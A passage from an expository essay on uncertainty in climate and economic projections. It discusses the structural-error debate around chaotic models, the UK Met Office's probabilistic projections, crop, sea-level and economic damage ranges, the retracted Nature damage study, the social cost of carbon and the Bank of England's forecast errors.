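Knowing the starting state perfectly does not remove the effect of errors in the model. To represent an imperfectly known start, Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values forward under both the true rule and the model's, and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. The two sets of probabilities overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight, when the model gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen and almost none to those that did.

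They repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen clouds. At week eight, the model's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example.

Even the small errors at week four could bankrupt a casino. Frigg and colleagues imagined one that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead and pays out at the model's odds, so that an event the model gives a probability of 1% pays a hundred times the stake. If the event's real probability is 10%, every pound staked returns ten on average. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. They had no information that the casino lacked, and each bet a tenth of their money on all events within a certain band of probabilities. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money and two were broke. In the 2,048 repetitions, most casinos with £1 million in capital failed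 within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

As one remedy, they tried setting a minimum probability. When the casino treated every event as at least 5% likely, only two gamblers still won. One won when the minimum was 10%, and none did when it was 20%. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, because the values for an event and its opposite can add up to more than one. Frigg and colleagues accept this and argue that someone who knows a model is imperfect has no good reason to use its exact probabilities as betting odds.

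The forecasts failed quickly because small differences in the logistic map double every week on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to 0.64 in about seven weeks. Almost any error of that size would have done similar damage while the forecasts were still close together. Weather forecasters add noise to widen the spread of their forecasts and test their odds against past outcomes. The apprentice did neither, and nobody can run such a test for the 2080s.

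### How far the pond example reaches

Frigg and colleagues used the idea of structural stability to extend their argument beyond one pond. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its paths the same, apart from some stretching. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by any structurally stable one. Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a non-linear model for prediction has to argue that it is stable rather than assume it. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that probabilities generally diverge in unstable systems.

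Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker property than chaos. In a chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state leads to a quite different outcome, and the rate of divergence can be calculated. A system lacks structural stability if even one very similar system has a different pattern of paths, however small the numerical difference and however long it takes to appear. Almost all the other similar systems might predict very well, and people already predict the motion of the planets without first proving structural stability.

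Smale's theorem does not establish how common unstable systems are either, because it concerns which systems lie near which others, not what share of them has a given property. For example, there is a rational number as close as you like to any point on the number line, yet the rational numbers together have zero length. Nabergall and colleagues add that the usual definition requires a rule that can be run backwards, so it does not apply to the logistic map. Both 0.3 and 0.7 lead to 0.84, so the pond's past cannot be worked out from its present.

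They also prove two theorems against measuring closeness by the largest error after one step:

- **Any disturbance can count as small.** Take any rule with bounded values and add a small enough multiple of any other bounded function. The one-step error can then be as small as one likes. Among the "close" neighbours of the logistic map there are therefore some that soon diverge from it and others that stay near it for as long as one likes.
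- **Large terms can cancel.** Infinitely many polynomials have coefficients close to 1 in size and yet stay near zero for all values between 0 and 1. For example, x⁵⁰ − x⁵¹ never exceeds 0.0073 there.

The first theorem is more damaging because it means that the pond shows only what can happen to a nearly correct model, not that this usually happens or that climate models have this kind of error. The second is a weaker objection to this pair of rules. Nabergall and colleagues say that the extra term only looks small because r lies between 0 and 1, but r is a share of the pond's capacity, so it must lie in that range. In the simplified form above, both the term and its slope are small. Their algebra for this pair also wrongly puts the largest gap at r = 0.5, where the two rules agree exactly, but neither theorem depends on this error.

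Nabergall and colleagues acknowledge that structural error can be harmful, and they give several examples. Models without the chemistry that takes place on polar clouds could not have predicted the ozone hole from any starting state. Some climate models simulate a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, while others with similar ocean mixing do not. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble forecast its landfall there, while the American ensemble forecast that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine each model and each use separately, and note that small changes such as retuning usually alter a model's climate very little.

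Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. This is easier to defend than the 2014 paper's claim that even "the slightest" structural error compromises a non-linear model. It also leaves open whether climate models are structurally unstable.

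Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides agree structural error can be a serious problem and differ mostly over how common it is. He notes that Smale's theorem allows whole classes of climate models to be stable, but argues that stability is still relevant. A model whose set of long-run states differs from the real climate's, for example because it lacks a second state of the ocean circulation, may mislead planners even if no formula gives how fast its error grows.

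### Errors in averages

The probabilities for the pond failed at week eight, when its exact state still depended on its starting state. Climate projections concern only statistics, and RealClimate (2005), a website run by climate scientists, notes that chaos does not necessarily make statistics unpredictable. The pond experiment partly supports this, because the two distributions grew similar again when Frigg and colleagues continued it to weeks 16 and 32.

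They answer that this was a feature of one pair of rules. They also point out, correctly, that two similar systems need not have similar long-run statistics, and that the climate under rising greenhouse gases has no fixed statistics to settle into. However, the evidence that structure matters for climate averages comes from differences between models rather than from chaos. Models with different formulas for clouds give climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. These errors are large and visible, and researchers can study them by observing clouds.

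Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for bad predictions. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can predict the planets' positions very precisely for any date that matters to them. A system without chaos can still be impossible to predict well if the initial uncertainty is too large. The reliability of a conclusion depends on whether it still holds when modelers vary the assumptions that the evidence leaves open.

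His example is the planets' orbits. Gravity must weaken with the square of the distance if the Sun lies at one focus of an ellipse, but grow in proportion to the distance if the Sun lies at the centre. For nearly circular orbits, astronomers could hardly distinguish the two cases with seventeenth-century instruments, so the shape of the orbit was poor evidence for the law of gravity even though Kepler's description was almost exactly right. By the same standard, it is safe to conclude that the world will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, because this holds for every plausible value of the feedbacks, but an exact 95th percentile for summer rain in one county may not be a safe conclusion.

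### How the UK projections produce percentiles

The dispute has a practical target. In 2009 the UK government published UKCP09, a set of projections by the Met Office, the national weather service, that gave probabilities for the climate of each 25 km square of the country. A linked program generated invented daily weather at a resolution of 5 km. UKCP18 updated the probabilities in 2018 with newer models and observations and kept the basic method, which has four steps:

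1. Run versions of one climate model with different parameter values. For UKCP09, the Met Office varied 31 parameters of its own model.
2. Fit an emulator, a fast statistical formula that estimates what the model would have produced for parameter values that nobody has run.
3. Give more weight to parameter values for which the simulated climate resembles the observed one.
4. Add a discrepancy term, an allowance for structural error, and read the percentiles off the resulting distribution.

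In an invented example with a single parameter p, model runs with p at 0, 0.5 and 1 warm by 2, 2.8 and 4 °C. The emulator is the curve 2 + 1.2p + 0.8p², which passes through all three points. For p = 0.7 it gives 3.2 °C instantly, whereas running the model might take weeks. A real emulator handles many parameters and also estimates its own error, which is largest for parameter values far from those in the actual runs.

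The Met Office estimated the discrepancy by using other centres' models as stand-ins for the real climate. For each one, it searched for the parameter values that made its own model most similar and recorded the remaining mismatch. If the weighted results have a mean of 3.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, and the mismatches have a mean of 0.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the combined mean is 3.4 °C and the combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78 °C. The 10th to 90th percentile range is then 2.4 to 4.4 °C, compared with 2.4 to 4.0 °C without the discrepancy.

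This improves on ignoring structural error, but it captures only errors on which the models differ. If every model, including the stand-ins, warms 1 °C too little because they all lack the same process, the true distribution is centred on 4.4 °C. That is the published 90th percentile, so the outcome has a 50% chance of exceeding it rather than 10%.

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth made this objection to UKCP09. In a passage that Dethier quotes, they compare the method to predicting Mercury's path with Newton's laws and then correcting the result with a term derived only from other Newtonian models. Dethier replies that the comparison undermines their objection, because Newton's laws misplace Mercury by about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width per century, which hardly anyone would notice. A shared error does harm only if it is large compared with the precision that a decision needs, and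 the Mercury example doesn't show how large climate models' shared errors are.

The objection is strongest for the most detailed results. Frigg and colleagues single out the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. That temperature depends on cities, soil moisture and stationary weather systems as well as global warming, and models share weaknesses in simulating several of these. Frigg and colleagues add that their criticism casts no doubt on human-caused climate change or its risks, which basic physics and observations support.

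Giving probabilities to all possible models would not solve the problem, in their view. Nobody can list the possible models, no natural rule says how much weight each should get, and the list might not include a correct one. *Escape from model land* reports from experience that in applied meteorology, geology and economics, events that models gave a very low probability, or could not produce at all, happen much too often.

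The Met Office presents its percentiles as measures of how strongly the evidence supports different outcomes, not as frequencies that anyone could check. The percentiles depend on the models, the observations and the method, and the Met Office says they may change as these improve. For UKCP09 it advised against using values below the 10th percentile or above the 90th, where the results depend most on the statistical assumptions. UKCP18 states that British summers could be between 0.9 and 5.4 °C warmer by 2070 under high emissions. On this reading, the range summarises the evidence, though a user may well mistake it for a guarantee that the outcome will fall outside it only one time in five.

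The critics and the Met Office disagree less than their language suggests, since both would oppose pricing an insurance policy on the 99th percentile. They differ over the middle of the distribution, where the critics want proof that shared errors are small and the Met Office relies on a dozen other models as the best available measure of those errors. UKCP18 also includes 28 global simulations with no probabilities attached, 15 from versions of the Met Office's model and 13 from other centres. An engineer designing a drain can test it against each simulation as well as against the percentiles. If the drain copes with the 90th percentile but floods in several of the simulations, its design depends too much on the statistical method.

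## From ranges of warming to ranges of impacts

Farmers and finance ministries care less about degrees of warming than about harvests, floods and incomes. Estimating the financial losses caused by emissions takes several calculations, and each adds uncertainty.

### From emissions to a farmer's income

Take maize in one region in the 2080s. The middle values in this table are invented:

| Link | Middle value | Main reasons for uncertainty |
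|---|---|---|
| Emissions to global warming | 3 °C | future emissions, climate sensitivity |
| Global to local warming | 1.2 °C per degree, so 3.6 °C | winds, soil moisture, internal variability |
| Local warming to harvest | 5% less per degree, so 18% less | crop models, soils, farmers' choices |
| Harvest to farm income | 0.5% less per 1% of harvest, so 9% less | prices, trade, insurance |

In projections of the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, uncertainty about emissions eventually matters more than uncertainty about the climate, according to *Quantifying both socioeconomic and climate uncertainty in coupled human–Earth systems analysis* (Morris, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025).

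The same amount of global warming can bring very different local changes. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues at Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research (UFZ) compared 42 climate models in the regions that grow much of the world's maize, wheat, soy and rice. At 2 °C of global warming, droughts there become over 50% more frequent in some models and no more frequent in others. UFZ's *Extreme global climate outcomes are possible even at 2°C of warming* reports that in ten of the models, drought increases considerably more at 2 °C than the average across all models at 4 °C. The researchers add that this does not make 2 °C as bad overall as 4 °C.

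Projected damages also depend on when in the year local warming occurs. Many damage calculations add the average annual warming to every day's temperature. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner (2026), in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, let the warming differ between seasons. This lowered projected mid-century growth by a further 0.052 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.015 to 0.088. Over 25 years, a reduction of 0.052 points a year would leave an economy 1.3% smaller.

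The choice of soil data can also change projected harvests. In *Uncertainty in soil data can outweigh climate impact signals*, Folberth, Skalský and colleagues (2016) found that, in simulations without fertiliser, the choice of soil type generally changed yields more than year-to-year weather did.

The last step from warming to impacts depends on markets. A poor harvest raises food prices, which partly offsets the losses of farmers who still have something to sell but hurts everyone who buys food. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) also lists low rivers that stop cargo ships, heat that slows workers, and more expensive insurance. Some places gain, for example from lower heating bills or from firms that move there. Part of one region's loss is therefore another's gain, and the two can cancel out in a global total.

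### How a curved damage function changes a range

Economists often compress the links from warming to money into a damage function, a formula that gives the loss for each level of warming. A common form is proportional to the square of the warming:

loss = 0.5% × T²

If warming is 3 ± 1 °C, the loss is 2% of output at 2 °C, 4.5% at 3 °C and 8% at 4 °C, so a symmetric range of warming produces a lopsided range of losses. If 2 and 4 °C are equally likely, the mean loss is 5%, more than the 4.5% at the mean warming, because warming of 4 °C rather than 3 °C adds 3.5 percentage points to the loss, while warming of 2 °C reduces it by only 2.5.

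For any distribution of warming with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this function gives

mean loss = 0.5% × (μ² + σ²)

Increasing the standard deviation of warming from 1 to 2 °C raises the mean loss from 5% to 6.5%, even though the best estimate is still 3 °C. Putting only the average warming into the formula therefore underestimates the average loss.

How far the mean loss exceeds the loss at 3 °C depends on the shape of the curve. The function 4.5% × (T/3)⁴ also gives a loss of 4.5% at 3 °C, but it gives 0.9% at 2 °C and 14.2% at 4 °C, and the mean of those two losses is about 7.6%. The two functions would be hard to distinguish using measurements near today's climate, since at 1.5 °C the earlier function gives a loss of 1.1% and this one gives 0.3%.

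*NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, by the think tank Carbon Tracker, criticises the use of T squared for assuming that damage will be smooth and gradual. *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models* (2026) describes the data behind many damage formulas as severely limited, decades old or both. A formula that depends only on T also ignores the speed of warming. If warming is slow, owners can use a harbour or a power station until it wears out and then replace it, but fast warming forces them to write it off before then.

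### When uncertainties add, cancel or multiply

When independent errors are added, the standard deviation of their sum grows more slowly than the number of errors, because their variances add. Suppose harvests in ten equally important regions each have a standard deviation of 10%. The average harvest has a standard deviation of 3.2% if the regions vary independently, but 8.3% if every pair has a correlation of 0.65, in which case spreading the risk over ten regions reduces it only slightly. Real regions fall between these cases. The UFZ team notes that weather in neighbouring regions tends to be strongly correlated while weather in distant ones is largely not, so global risk can't be worked out from local ranges alone.

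Errors partly cancel when one cause affects the result in opposite directions. Carbon dioxide raises temperatures but also helps some crops, such as wheat, grow. Suppose that under low emissions heat cuts the wheat harvest by 8% and the extra carbon dioxide adds 5%, and that under high emissions the figures are 20% and 12%. The heat losses differ by 12 points between the scenarios, but the net losses, 3% and 8%, differ by only 5 points. Treating the two effects as independent would make the range of net losses far too wide.

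In the maize example the four factors multiply, and people who multiply their worst cases can get a loss far less likely than any one of those cases. Suppose the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.5 times its middle value. Using that percentile for every factor multiplies the loss by 1.5⁴, or about five, and raises it from the middle estimate of 9% to 46%. But if the factors are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed, the variances of the logarithms add. With four equal variances, the standard deviation is twice that of a single factor, so the 95th percentile of the loss is only 1.5² times the middle value, or 20%. The chance of a loss above 46% is about one in 2,000, while the chance of any given factor exceeding its 95th percentile is one in 20.

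The factors may not be independent. Dry soil heats up more and leaves plants less able to tolerate heat, so high local warming and high crop losses can occur together. If all four factors always rose and fell together, 46% would be the 95th percentile. Multiplying worst cases is a reasonable stress test for a food reserve, as long as nobody describes the result as a one-in-twenty risk.

### Crop yields

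In *Exploring uncertainties in global crop yield projections in a large ensemble*, Müller, Franke and colleagues (2021) combined nine crop models with up to 45 CMIP5 and 34 CMIP6 climate models, under three levels of forcing. They covered maize, rice, soybean, and spring and winter wheat.

Running every combination would have taken too much computing, so the researchers fitted emulators to earlier runs. In those runs, each crop model had simulated 31 years of harvests for each of up to 1,404 combinations of temperature, water, carbon dioxide, fertiliser and crop variety.

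Overall, the crop models and the climate models contributed about equally to the variance. The crop models contributed more for wheat and maize, and the climate models contributed more for soybean and rice. The median change in total calories ranged from +1% to −19% with CMIP6 climates, compared with +5% to −13% with CMIP5.

If crop and climate models each account for half of the variance, perfect knowledge of the future climate would narrow the range of projected yields by only 29%. In a single country, crop models can contribute more to the spread than climate models. In *Climate change impact on wheat and maize growth in Ethiopia*, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for wheat was 71–80% when the crop-growth formulas varied and 11–25% when the climate models varied.

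The global range probably leaves out some of the worst outcomes. The emulators' training data stopped at 6 °C of local warming, so Müller and colleagues treated any greater warming as 6 °C. Under the highest forcing, 22% of all cropland and 29% of spring wheat land passed that limit late in the century in the average CMIP6 model. The calculation also uses 31-year averages, which hide single disastrous years. The simple split of variance assumes that all nine crop models are equally plausible, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

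### Sea level

Crop researchers can run several models of the process they disagree about, but the largest uncertainties about sea level concern processes that many models omit or represent crudely.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected that by 2100 sea level would rise above its 1995–2014 average by 0.44 to 0.76 m under the middle scenario, SSP2-4.5, and by 0.63 to 1.01 m under SSP5-8.5. These are "likely" ranges, meaning the IPCC sees at least a two-thirds chance that the rise under each scenario will fall within them. They include the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers, and those changes in the ice sheets that scientists understand fairly well.

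Two processes in Antarctica could add much more to sea level. In places, the ice sheet rests on ground that lies below sea level and slopes down towards the interior. As the edge retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows faster into the sea, so the retreat can sustain itself. The floating shelves that hold back the ice may also break up and expose cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight. Researchers disagree about how fast either process would happen and whether cliff collapse would spread at all.

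The IPCC therefore kept the fastest ice loss out of the likely range and described it separately. It could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 under very high emissions. It had low confidence in both figures and gave no probability for them.

Fitting a normal curve to the likely range gives a very different answer. If 0.63 to 1.01 m covers exactly two thirds of the probability, the standard deviation is about 0.2 m, and a rise of 2 m is about six standard deviations above the middle. The curve gives such a rise a chance of less than one in 100 million, but this probability comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from evidence about how ice behaves.

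The upper end of the range matters because flood damage often starts at a threshold. If sea level has a 90% chance of rising 0.8 m and a 10% chance of rising 1.6 m, the average rise is 0.88 m. A sea wall that allows for 1 m would cope with that average but would still have a 10% chance of failing. Sea level will also keep rising after 2100. Past emissions have already committed the planet to higher seas, according to *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

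### Economic losses and the weather of particular years

Economists can estimate national losses from the bottom up, by adding up the costs of crop failures, lost working hours and other effects. They can also work from the top down, by measuring how economic growth has varied with past weather and applying that relationship to a projected climate.

Schwarzwald and Lenssen (2022), in *The importance of internal climate variability in climate impact projections*, asked how much of the uncertainty in estimates of climate impacts comes from internal variability, the chance fluctuations in the climate. They took published relationships between temperature and maize yields, deaths and output per person in the continental United States, and applied them to 414 runs from large ensembles of seven climate models. Internal variability made up more than half of the climate uncertainty in some cases,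 including projections of deaths in the early 21st century, and its share fell over time.

Schwarzwald and Lenssen (2023) explain in *Understanding the Sources of Climate Uncertainty in Projections of Climate Impacts* that the split among sources of uncertainty also depended on the shape of the relationship between temperature and impact. Deaths rise in both heat and cold, so their curve is U-shaped. In an invented example, extra deaths are proportional to (T − 20)², where T is the temperature in °C. If warming moves the average temperature from 19 to 21 °C, the number of extra deaths stays the same, because both temperatures are one degree from the minimum. But from 21 °C, a chance departure of one degree either removes the extra deaths or quadruples them. The U-shaped curve therefore partly cancels the effect of warming but not the effect of chance. Where damage rises steadily with temperature,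 the choice of scenario matters more in the long run.

These shares describe only the uncertainty about climate, since the relationships between temperature and damage stayed fixed. Waidelich, Batibeniz and colleagues (2024) also varied those relationships in *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature*, using 33 climate models and six measures of temperature and rain. They estimated that at 3 °C of global warming, world output would be 10.0% lower than if the climate of recent decades continued, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 5.1 to 14.9%. For damage from annual temperature, which made up nearly all of the total, most of the uncertainty came from the fitted relationship between temperature and damage. For rainfall and extremes, it came mainly from internal variability.

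The estimated loss also depended on the choice of variables. It was 8.2% when annual rainfall was the only control. When the researchers controlled for variability and extremes, the share of people living in countries with at least a 5% chance of losing a fifth of their output also rose, from 4% to 17%. The main analysis still leaves out damage from droughts, for which the researchers found no clear statistical link to growth.

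Damage estimates also depend heavily on whether an economy recovers from bad weather. Suppose each hot year cuts output by 0.2%. If the economy catches up every time, output is never more than 0.2% below its normal path, but if it never catches up, output is 9.5% below that path after 50 hot years. Waidelich and colleagues say this assumption of lasting harm is why some other estimates are much higher than theirs.

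### The retracted estimate for mid-century

In *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, 2024), Kotz, Levermann and Wenz tried to measure how long the harm lasts instead of assuming it. They used growth figures for regions within countries, about 20 per country, and allowed weather to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards. They projected that average income in 2049 would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11–29%, regardless of emissions until then. Their estimate of the damage, 38 trillion dollars a year, made headlines around the world.

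Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang checked the result by leaving out one country at a time, according to the Daily Herald. For most countries, this hardly changed the result, but Uzbekistan was an exception. EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that without Uzbekistan the projected loss dropped from 19% to 6% by 2050, and from 62% to 23% by 2100. In the data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000 and recovered about as sharply ten years later. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the false collapse came from converting the figures for 1995–99 at the wrong exchange rate.

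The other criticism concerned the width of the range. Kotz and colleagues had treated the regions of a country as independent sources of evidence. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, examined the residuals, the part of growth that the fitted model does not explain, and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. For a simple average, N equally correlated regions are worth

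N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With N at 20 and ρ at 0.65, that is 1.5. A standard error that assumes 20 independent regions is then about 3.7 times too small. The regression is more complicated than an average, but the problem is the same. When Schötz allowed for correlation within countries, annual temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. The year in which losses under high and low emissions become distinguishable moved from 2049 to beyond 2100.

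In August 2025, Kotz and colleagues published a revision that corrected the Uzbek data, added controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate of the loss fell to 17%, and the likely range widened to 6–31%. The estimated yearly damage fell to 32 trillion dollars, about five times the cost of holding warming to 2 °C, down from six, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

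Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision did not resolve the objection, because the missing correlations come from sharing an economy rather than from being close together. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations decay with distance. Schötz's averages suggest how both statements can be true:

| Distance between regions | Same country | Different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 km | 0.65 | 0.17 |
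| Over 1,000 km | 0.66 | −0.02 |

The average correlation across all pairs of regions falls with distance because most distant pairs lie in different countries. Within a single country, the average does not fall with distance. A 500 km limit therefore misses much of the correlation in countries as large as China or the United States, and the 6–31% range is probably still too narrow. However, these averages come from the original fit, and the extra controls may have removed some of the correlation.

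*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they plan to submit a new version for peer review, but no replacement seems to have been published. Before the retraction, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the damage function into its scenarios. NGFS's *Statement regarding physical risk estimates* notes the retraction and says that it had warned users in August.

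The retraction does not show that losses will be small. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the institute's own estimates, from different data, agree with those of Kotz and colleagues in sign and order of magnitude. That agreement is fairly loose, since losses of 6% and 31% might both count as the same order of magnitude. Past growth provides only a limited check on damage estimates. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) added published damage estimates to the growth forecasts that the International Monetary Fund made between 1990 and 2023. This reduced the forecasts' average error by about 6% at best, so most of the error had other causes.

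### The social cost of carbon

Governments that weigh a climate policy against its cost need the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists call this the social cost of carbon, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Project population, income, emissions and warming.
2. Repeat the projection with a small extra amount of carbon dioxide in one year.
3. Use a damage function to find the extra loss in every later year.
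4. Convert each future loss to its value today, add them up and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

Repeating this thousands of times, with different values for climate sensitivity, growth and damage, gives a distribution. Its upper tail is long because several factors multiply and some of them rise together. For example, if the extra carbon dioxide warms one world from 2 to 2.01 °C and another, twice as sensitive, from 4 to 4.02 °C, the squared damage function gives an added loss of 0.02% of output in the first world and 0.08% in the second. Doubling the sensitivity quadruples the cost because the gas causes twice as much warming and each hundredth of a degree does twice as much damage.

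Kevin Rennert and colleagues published such a distribution in 2022. With a discount rate of 2%, the mean was 185 dollars per tonne, with a 5–95% range of 44 to 413 dollars. Deaths from heat and cold, together with farming losses, made up almost all of the mean, so disagreement between crop models directly affects the estimated cost per tonne.

The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future loss counts for less today, moves the whole distribution:

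| Discount rate | Value today of $100 lost in 100 years | Mean social cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $23 | $308 |
| 2% | $14 | $185 |
| 2.5% | $8 | $118 |
| 3% | $5 | $80 |

The middle column uses a constant rate. Rennert and colleagues used the listed rates for the near future and then let them vary with economic growth, which is very uncertain over centuries.

The damage function is the other assumption that can change the result severalfold, mainly depending on whether warming lowers output for a year or slows growth permanently. Possible tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, would probably lengthen the upper tail further, but EDHEC Climate Institute notes that economic studies generally leave them out.

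The discount rate depends partly on how much people today think they owe to people in the future, so measurement cannot settle it completely. A single range across all four rates would mix disagreement about that obligation with scientific uncertainty about clouds and crops. A separate distribution for each rate lets readers see how much of the spread comes from the science and how much from the choice of rate.

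## What carries over to economic projections

The social cost of carbon depends on people's incomes in 2100 and beyond, so every estimate of it includes an economic forecast for a century or more. Economists' ranges, like climate scientists', widen with the horizon, but the growth of tiny errors in the starting state is not the main cause.

### Three ways for an error to grow

Small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially until they saturate. Most errors in an economic forecast come from events after the forecast date. Suppose that in a typical year a shock moves the level of output up or down by 2%, that its effect lasts, and that each year's shock is independent of the others. The variances add up, so after n years the standard deviation is

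2% × √n

which is 10% after 25 years and 20% after 100. An error that doubled every year would go from 2% in year one to more than 100% in year seven. Under the square-root law, the first doubling takes until year 4, the second until year 16 and the third until year 64.

Other quantities, such as inflation in a country whose central bank has a credible target, tend to return to a normal level. If 30% of any departure disappears each year, the same shocks never produce a standard deviation above 2.8%, because old shocks fade as fast as new ones arrive. On a chart this looks like saturation in a chaotic system, where each small error grows until the forecast is worthless, but here each error starts to shrink as soon as it occurs.

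The average growth rate may also be uncertain. If the forecaster's estimate is off by 0.5 percentage points a year, the projected level will be off by a factor of e^(0.005t) after t years, or about 1.65 after a century.

| Source of error | 1 year | 25 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shocks of 2% a year | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| The same shocks, fading by 30% a year | 2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
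| Average growth off by 0.5 points a year | 0.5% | 13% | 65% |

If a projection includes both lasting shocks and uncertain average growth, the shocks contribute more to the variance for the first 16 years. After a century, uncertainty about average growth accounts for 86% of the variance. The main source of uncertainty therefore changes with the horizon, as it does in climate projections.

Better data on the present improve economic projections much less than they improve weather forecasts. If the estimate of today's output has a standard deviation of 1% and lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 2% a year, the projection's standard deviation after four years is 4.1%. Perfect knowledge of today's output would reduce it only to 4%.

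### Looking for chaos in economic data

An economy could still be chaotic. In the 1980s, economists showed that simple growth models can produce irregular booms and slumps without any outside shock. But chaotic and random series can look alike. The two-line rule that Lorenz used for the peaks of his system produces a series whose successive values are uncorrelated. Only a plot of each value against the next reveals the rule, because the points lie on two straight lines, while random data fill the whole square.

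William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman based a test on a related idea. It counts the share of pairs of values in a series that lie close together, C(1), and the share of pairs of stretches of m successive values that do, C(m). If the values are independent,

C(m) = C(1)^m

so if 30% of pairs of single values are close, 9% of pairs of two-value stretches should be. A chaotic series has more close stretches than this, because close values have close successors. But a series in which calm and turbulent periods cluster also has more, and that requires no chaos.

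Brock and Chera Sayers reported in 1988 that several American series, including employment and industrial production, were non-linear, but they found only weak evidence of chaos. William Barnett and Ping Chen reported chaos in measures of the American money supply that same year, but James Ramsey, Sayers and Philip Rothman re-examined the data in 1990 and were not convinced. David Hsieh concluded in 1991 that changing volatility, rather than chaos, explained the non-linearity in American stock returns. In 2003 Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton estimated the Lyapunov exponent of output in several countries, with a margin of error. In many cases they could reject a positive exponent, which counts against chaos, but they warned that short samples and noise might have affected the result.

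The United States has only about 320 quarterly figures for gross domestic product (GDP) since 1947. One common test for chaos estimates a system's dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe its long-run behaviour. According to a rule of thumb from the physicist David Ruelle, such an estimate is credible only if it is well below 2 log₁₀ N, where N is the number of observations. For 320 quarters the limit is five, so chaos involving 20 or 100 variables would look like noise.

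Measurement errors make chaos even harder to detect, because the tests must measure how fast tiny differences grow, and noise hides those differences. If the noise is 5% of a series' full range, a difference can double only about four times between rising above the noise and filling the range. The tests give no good reason to believe that economies are chaotic, but they were unlikely to detect chaos as complex as the atmosphere's. Whether economies are chaotic may not matter much to forecasters, since shocks and poor models already cause large errors.

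### What the Bank of England got wrong, by horizon

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) measures the errors of its own forecasts at four horizons. These are the typical errors (root mean squares) in percentage points:

| | Current quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Inflation, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
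| GDP growth, 2015–19 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GDP growth, 2022–25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

In both periods, the inflation error levelled off within two years, as it should for a quantity that returns to its mean, but the level was eight times as high in the second period. The ceiling on weather errors changes mainly with the season, and forecasters can calculate it in advance, but nobody in 2019 could have calculated the level that the inflation error would reach in the second period.

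The error in growth forecasts for 2022–25 was already 1.3 points for the current quarter, only slightly smaller than the error for a year ahead, partly because statisticians later revised the GDP data heavily. The economy's starting state is poorly known, but the error did not multiply over the following year as it would in a chaotic system.

Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Bank staff put actual energy prices into their models and found that these explained about half of the error. Other global influences explained most of the rest. Climate scientists do a similar check when they run a model with the actual forcing. The Bank kept underestimating inflation and wage growth after 2022, so its models may also have been flawed.

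Other methods did no better than the Bank's. Over 2015–25, a formula that predicted inflation only from past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead, but equally large two and three years ahead. The average of outside forecasters was about as accurate as the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. Averaging forecasts helped little when all the forecasters had failed to foresee the same war, just as averaging climate models does not remove an error they share.

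### How the Bank built its fan charts

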